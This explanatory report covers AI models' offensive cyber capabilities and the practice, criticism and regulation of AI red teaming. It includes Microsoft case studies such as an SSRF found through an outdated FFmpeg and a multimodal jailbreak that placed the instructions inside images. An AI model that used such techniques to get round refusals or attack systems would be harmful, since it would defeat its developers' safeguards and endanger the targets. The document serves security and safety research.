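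*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes conditions that favoured the attackers. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The computers in Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. In Eligible Receiver, by contrast, a marine had kept the NSA's team out of one target. A setup error in a router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

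Zero Energy was in some ways harder to attack than a real company, because it had no careless users and no forgotten old equipment. The results are good evidence that these models can defeat strong technical defences, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could avoid an alert security team.

UK AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded at none of the challenges in the top "elite" class on real software and hardware, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It succeeded at 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones.

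### More flaws found than fixed

CVE is a numbered list of publicly known software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another count gave 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI, and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

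If that share applies to both years, the number of exploited flaws still rose from about 670 to 1,400. Google's researchers, who evidently count differently, found 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig 2026, *Google*).

Fixing flaws has been much slower than finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, and by 2 November its public record listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that in about two months the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

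The comparison by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, makes the gap look too wide. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that Anthropic counted 629 flaws for which developers had released a fix, whether or not they had replied to its report. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to developers, so they had fixed about one in eight of those they could act on. The public record also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

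By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of roughly 29,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they checked to be valid, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that developers do not intend to fix. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were harder to convince. By VulnCheck's count, they rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess.

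Checking also took longer than discovery in the AES work, where the model found its improvement in a week and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Why old evidence loses weight

Schneier's argument rests on the failures of capable attackers, but attackers who were capable in 2020 may not be by the standards of 2026. Users now need to know whether a system has flaws that today's attackers could find, including ones that earlier attackers had almost no chance of finding. Suppose again that 90 percent of new ciphers are flawed. If the old attacks would have caught 99 percent of the flawed ones, a cipher that survived them has about an 8 percent chance of being flawed. If they would have caught only 80 percent of the ciphers that today's attackers could break, that chance rises to about 64 percent.

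Lower prices also make a history without breaches weaker evidence that a system is secure. Many systems may have survived only because their contents were not worth weeks of an expert's time, and an attacker who can make a serious attempt for $168 can afford to attack them.

A cipher's record of going unbroken therefore became weaker evidence of its security, especially if few people had studied it. AES had faced decades of skilled attack, so one more skilled attacker changed little. A little-known cipher may have gone unbroken only because nobody tried to break it, and Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

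Test results may also go out of date within months. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or about sixfold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded that trend.

### Whether defenders can attack first

Defenders can run the same models before criminals do. The attack on HAWK, for example, came before anyone depended on the scheme. UK AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects that led to repairs in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely.

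Anderson's calculation about a product with a million bugs suggests when this should work. Start with his original hours of testing, 1,000 a year for the attacker and ten million for the defender, and suppose that AI speeds up both sides equally:

| Speed-up | Bugs the attacker finds in a year | How many of those the defender misses | Bugs the defender has to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.99 | 10,000 |
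| 10 times | 10 | 9 | 95,000 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37 | 632,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 0.05 | nearly 1 million |

A moderate speed-up in finding bugs helps the attacker, who finds more of them while the defender still misses many, but a very large speed-up helps the defender, who finds almost every bug. The defender benefits only by fixing the bugs, though, and the Glasswing figures suggest that developers cannot yet fix them fast enough.

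Some developers are fixing flaws faster. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program, work out what the fix changed, and attack anyone who has not updated.

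Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while defence often has no such signal. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve it.

The defenders' head start may be short. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at attack tasks, and the gaps were smaller in later tests.

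Until autumn 2026, the record number of fixes had not come with a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attackers used software originally designed for red teams. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so defenders could have found them first without AI.

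## What AI red teaming kept from security practice, and what the law asks of it

The NSA team that attacked military networks in 1997 had a defined target and written permission, and it reported the weaknesses it found to the office that ran the networks. By contrast, someone hired to red team a chatbot may have only a login and a list of forbidden topics. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha and colleagues argue that AI teams have not yet adopted much of what network red teams learned, and that their work should become a specialised branch of network red teaming.

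Their main evidence is a systematic review, apparently a 2025 study by the Software Engineering Institute, the research centre at Carnegie Mellon University where Sinha works. The reviewers read 69 papers on network red teams and 99 on AI red teams, and recorded which stages of an exercise each paper described. No AI paper described preparing the exercise with the system's owner, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or breaking into its ordinary software. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and no network paper did. According to OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens*, the institute's study also criticised how AI teams assess the impact of their findings.

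The review covers published work, which may differ from actual practice. A researcher with a new jailbreak has little reason to write about contracts and scanning, so the real gap is probably smaller, especially at companies whose AI testers came from security.

### The two practices compared

| | Network red team | AI red team |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A particular kind of attacker, often based on intelligence about real groups | Often any user, or not stated |
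| Rules of engagement | A written agreement with the owner | For outsiders, often only the developer's usage policy |
| Scope | Computers, buildings and staff | Usually the model alone |
| Reporting | A report to the owner, with agreed rules for telling others | No standard format |
| Repair | Often a small change to code or settings | More training or another filter, which may leave the weakness in place |
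| Retesting | Repeat the attack after the repair | Repeat it many times, because the output varies, and check for side effects |

A team with a vague threat model can waste effort. Sinha and colleagues cite complaints that jailbreak researchers compete for slightly higher success rates without asking whether an attacker could find the same information with a web search. The choice of tools also limits what a team can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank test, in which lockpicks help a tester get into the building but look suspicious on someone trying to talk the staff into helping. An AI team that only sends prompts to a model will miss a badly protected database behind it.

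The narrow scope is a problem because attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, based on a workshop in December 2024, points out that how much a language model helps a hacker depends partly on the network under attack. Testers therefore can't measure that help by testing the model alone.

Some researchers think AI differs enough from other software to need its own bug bounties and disclosure centres, and that security's rules could hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or the software. Their argument is convincing for theft and fraud, but less so for harm that involves no attacker.

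A network red team's rules of engagement protect it legally and set out who will warn other affected organisations and when the team may publish its findings. The usage policies of leading AI companies often give outside researchers no comparable protection. Sinha and colleagues also fault the researchers for often skipping the usual steps for disclosing a flaw responsibly.

Poor coordination can leave a known flaw unfixed in other companies' products. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a platform for reporting AI flaws and coordinating the response, which the Software Engineering Institute and its partners introduced in July 2026. Better reporting channels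 will help only if the reports are useful. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, an interview study by Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented at DEF CON in 2026, describes a gap between what red-team reports contain and what people need to improve red teaming.

Repair is the hardest part of security practice to copy, because many weaknesses in models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues advise developers to treat each jailbreak technique as a class of flaws, with each working prompt as one example, and to design products that stay safe when the model fails. They think developers still have time to do this because AI products are not yet tied to insecure designs, unlike the internet, which depends on an insecure system for routing traffic that is now too widespread to replace.

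### Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's earlier red-teaming work and became official in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. At first it looked for ordinary software flaws and for ways to fool classifiers. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

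The team kept much of its security training. It describes each attack by the system, the person the team is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the harm that could follow. Where possible, it takes the names of methods from ATT&CK and ATLAS, MITRE's similar catalogue for AI. The team first identifies the possible harm and then plans attacks that could cause it, so a model that helps novelists needs different tests from the same model summarising patients' records.

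The main change from security practice is that the person the team imitates may have no bad intentions. To test an image generator for gender bias, testers asked for pictures of a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and counted the men and women in the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

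#### A flaw in a video service

One of the paper's five case studies is about an application that used generative AI to process video. The team played a hostile user who could upload files. It scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video.

The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on their behalf. This is dangerous because a company's server can usually reach internal machines that the outsider cannot. The team uploaded a specially made file and checked the application's response for details of the internal network. A real attacker might have used the flaw to gain further access.

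The application's developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg. They also isolated it from the network, so that another flaw of the same kind would be much less useful to an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say whether the team attacked the repaired version. The case is good evidence for testing whole systems, because the team never had to fool the AI model, and a test of the model's answers would have missed the flaw.

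#### Simple attacks and repeated repairs

Attacks on the models themselves were often simple too. One model that read both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers put the instructions on a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, which need far more computing and usually full access to the model.

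Testers learn less from a successful prompt than they did from the FFmpeg flaw. They may not know how often the prompt will work, why it worked, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful. The team built a free tool, PyRIT, that generates prompts and scores replies in bulk, which helps with the first problem. The team still relies on specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons.

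Microsoft also separates finding flaws from fixing them, and leaves the fixes to its product teams. For its Phi-3 language models, the company alternated attacks and repairs over several rounds. The stated goal is to make an attack cost more than it is worth, since Bullwinkel and colleagues do not believe anyone can make a model completely secure. They expect developers to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a software flaw common in the early 2000s. That may be too hopeful, because a programmer can prevent an overflow by checking the length of an input, but nobody has found an equally simple check for planted instructions.

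In May 2026 Microsoft released another testing tool, RAMPART. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) explains that RAMPART is for engineers, while PyRIT is mainly for security researchers who attack a finished system. Microsoft wants safety testing to be continuous instead of "a periodic checkpoint", which suits products whose models change every few months.

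#### The outside alliance

In July 2026, Microsoft sought outside help through the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which Siva Kumar (2026) announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The company funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and began recruiting a network of specialists to join its tests, because no internal team knows every language, region and technical field.

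The University of Washington and New York University each received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*; NYU, 2026). If all 18 gifts were the same size, they totaled $450,000. Microsoft does not require particular results in return, which helps keep the universities' research independent. But Microsoft chose the recipients, and a research gift gives a university no say over when a product goes on sale.

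### The charge of "security theater"

The best-known criticism, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, the Gopher chatbot and early versions of Claude, and the 2023 event at DEF CON. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisers published examples of the behaviour for only three exercises and the full cost for none. Outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems.

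Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreement on who should do the testing, what access testers should have or what counts as a failure. Of these papers, 69 covered only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 covered only harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people more than it protects them.

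The evidence supports the complaint about secrecy better than the charge of "theater". A red team can do its job without stopping a release if the developer fixes the problems it finds. OpenAI, for example, limited access to DALL-E 2 after outside testers suggested it. The organisers at DEF CON had no power to block a release. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may test well in private, and they report that in all six cases red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Several of them also worked on *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so the two papers are not independent evidence of the same faults.

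Their remedy is a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version the team tested, what result would be unacceptable, and who must make the repairs. CSET suggests also testing a version of the model without safeguards for comparison, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Otherwise, testers who get no harmful answer cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or the model could not have produced one anyway.

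Sven Cattell, who founded DEF CON's AI Village and helped organise the conference's exercises, argued in *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* (2025) that the public could not properly red-team AI models because their documentation was too fragmented and inadequate. If a developer has not said what a model should do, testers cannot tell whether a strange answer is a flaw. The 2024 exercise tested a model against its published description, partly to address this problem. Some developers now publish long statements of how their models should behave. These give testers more to check answers against, but broad principles still leave many answers open to dispute.

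### Social context and pressure on testers

Other critics think typing prompts is too narrow a method. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) calls for teams to examine the organisation that built a model and the society that will use it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to begin before anyone writes code, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired. A team could then stop a bad idea while it is still easy to abandon. But red teaming would then be hard to distinguish from good management, and critics already complain that the term is too vague.

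*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides more direct evidence of what goes wrong inside organisations, from interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. Testing usually began after developers had finished the software, when any serious finding threatened the release date.

One team testing a weather-forecasting system got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The defenders could not repair the flaw. Managers had at first liked the team's invented weather disasters and considered using them for publicity, but later ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," a tester said. Another tester's boss hinted at the same preference on the fifth day of an exercise. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

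External rules could also narrow the work. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, which mainly showed whether the chatbot would repeat those words. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant firm on AI safety but was content to be the second least.

These interviews cannot show how common such pressure is, because Ren and colleagues found participants through social media and personal contacts, and more than half had less than a year of experience. But the accounts closely match the Defense Science Board's 2003 warning about red teams that lose their independence.

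The work can also harm the people who do it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare testers with social media moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder from the material they reviewed. Testers may also have to imagine themselves as abusers or terrorists, which can cause lasting guilt. Gillespie and colleagues present no new data and acknowledge that there is little research on testers in particular. Ren and colleagues' interviews support the concern. Most participants' employers offered no formal psychological help, and one company gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography to women, whom managers thought less likely to quit.

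Automation reduces some of this exposure, but people still have to label harmful material to train the automated judges. Employers could let testers refuse certain topics, take breaks and get counselling. Gillespie and colleagues warn that low use of counselling does not prove that nobody needs it, because testers may fear for their jobs or feel ashamed to ask.

### What the law requires

For a time, US policy relied heavily on red teaming. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition covered discriminatory answers and unexpected behaviour as well as deliberate misuse. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to give the government their red-team results, but the order set no standard for models to meet before release. President Donald Trump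 revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Federal agencies had not agreed on a definition of AI red teaming even while the order was in force. In November 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defined it in *AI Red Teaming* as evaluation by a third party. That definition excludes the tests Microsoft's AI red team runs on Microsoft's own products.

By 2026, federal work on AI testing relied partly on cooperation with companies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes joint work with that centre, part of NIST, on shared data and repeatable methods for attacking AI systems. This work does not create a test that products must pass, but federal agencies can still restrict a model under other laws, such as export controls.

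California has gone further with a law that took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest duty. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is presumed of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Developers of models that were on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

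The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand a developer's records, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Who chooses the testers | Who sees the results | Whether a failed test can stop a release |
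|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own testing | The company | The company, and anyone it tells | Only if the company decides to wait |
| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | The company | The federal government | Not under the order itself |
| California's law | The company | The public, in summary; the company may withhold trade secrets and security details | Not automatically; the state can fine a company that breaks the law |
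| EU AI Act | The company; the Commission can also appoint experts | The Commission's AI Office, on request | Not automatically; the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

The EU requires the largest banks to hire outside testers but lets AI developers test a model with their own staff. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 partly fills this gap. Developers that sign it promise to use independent evaluators as well, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. They also promise not to release a model whose systemic risks they judge unacceptable, but each developer decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.
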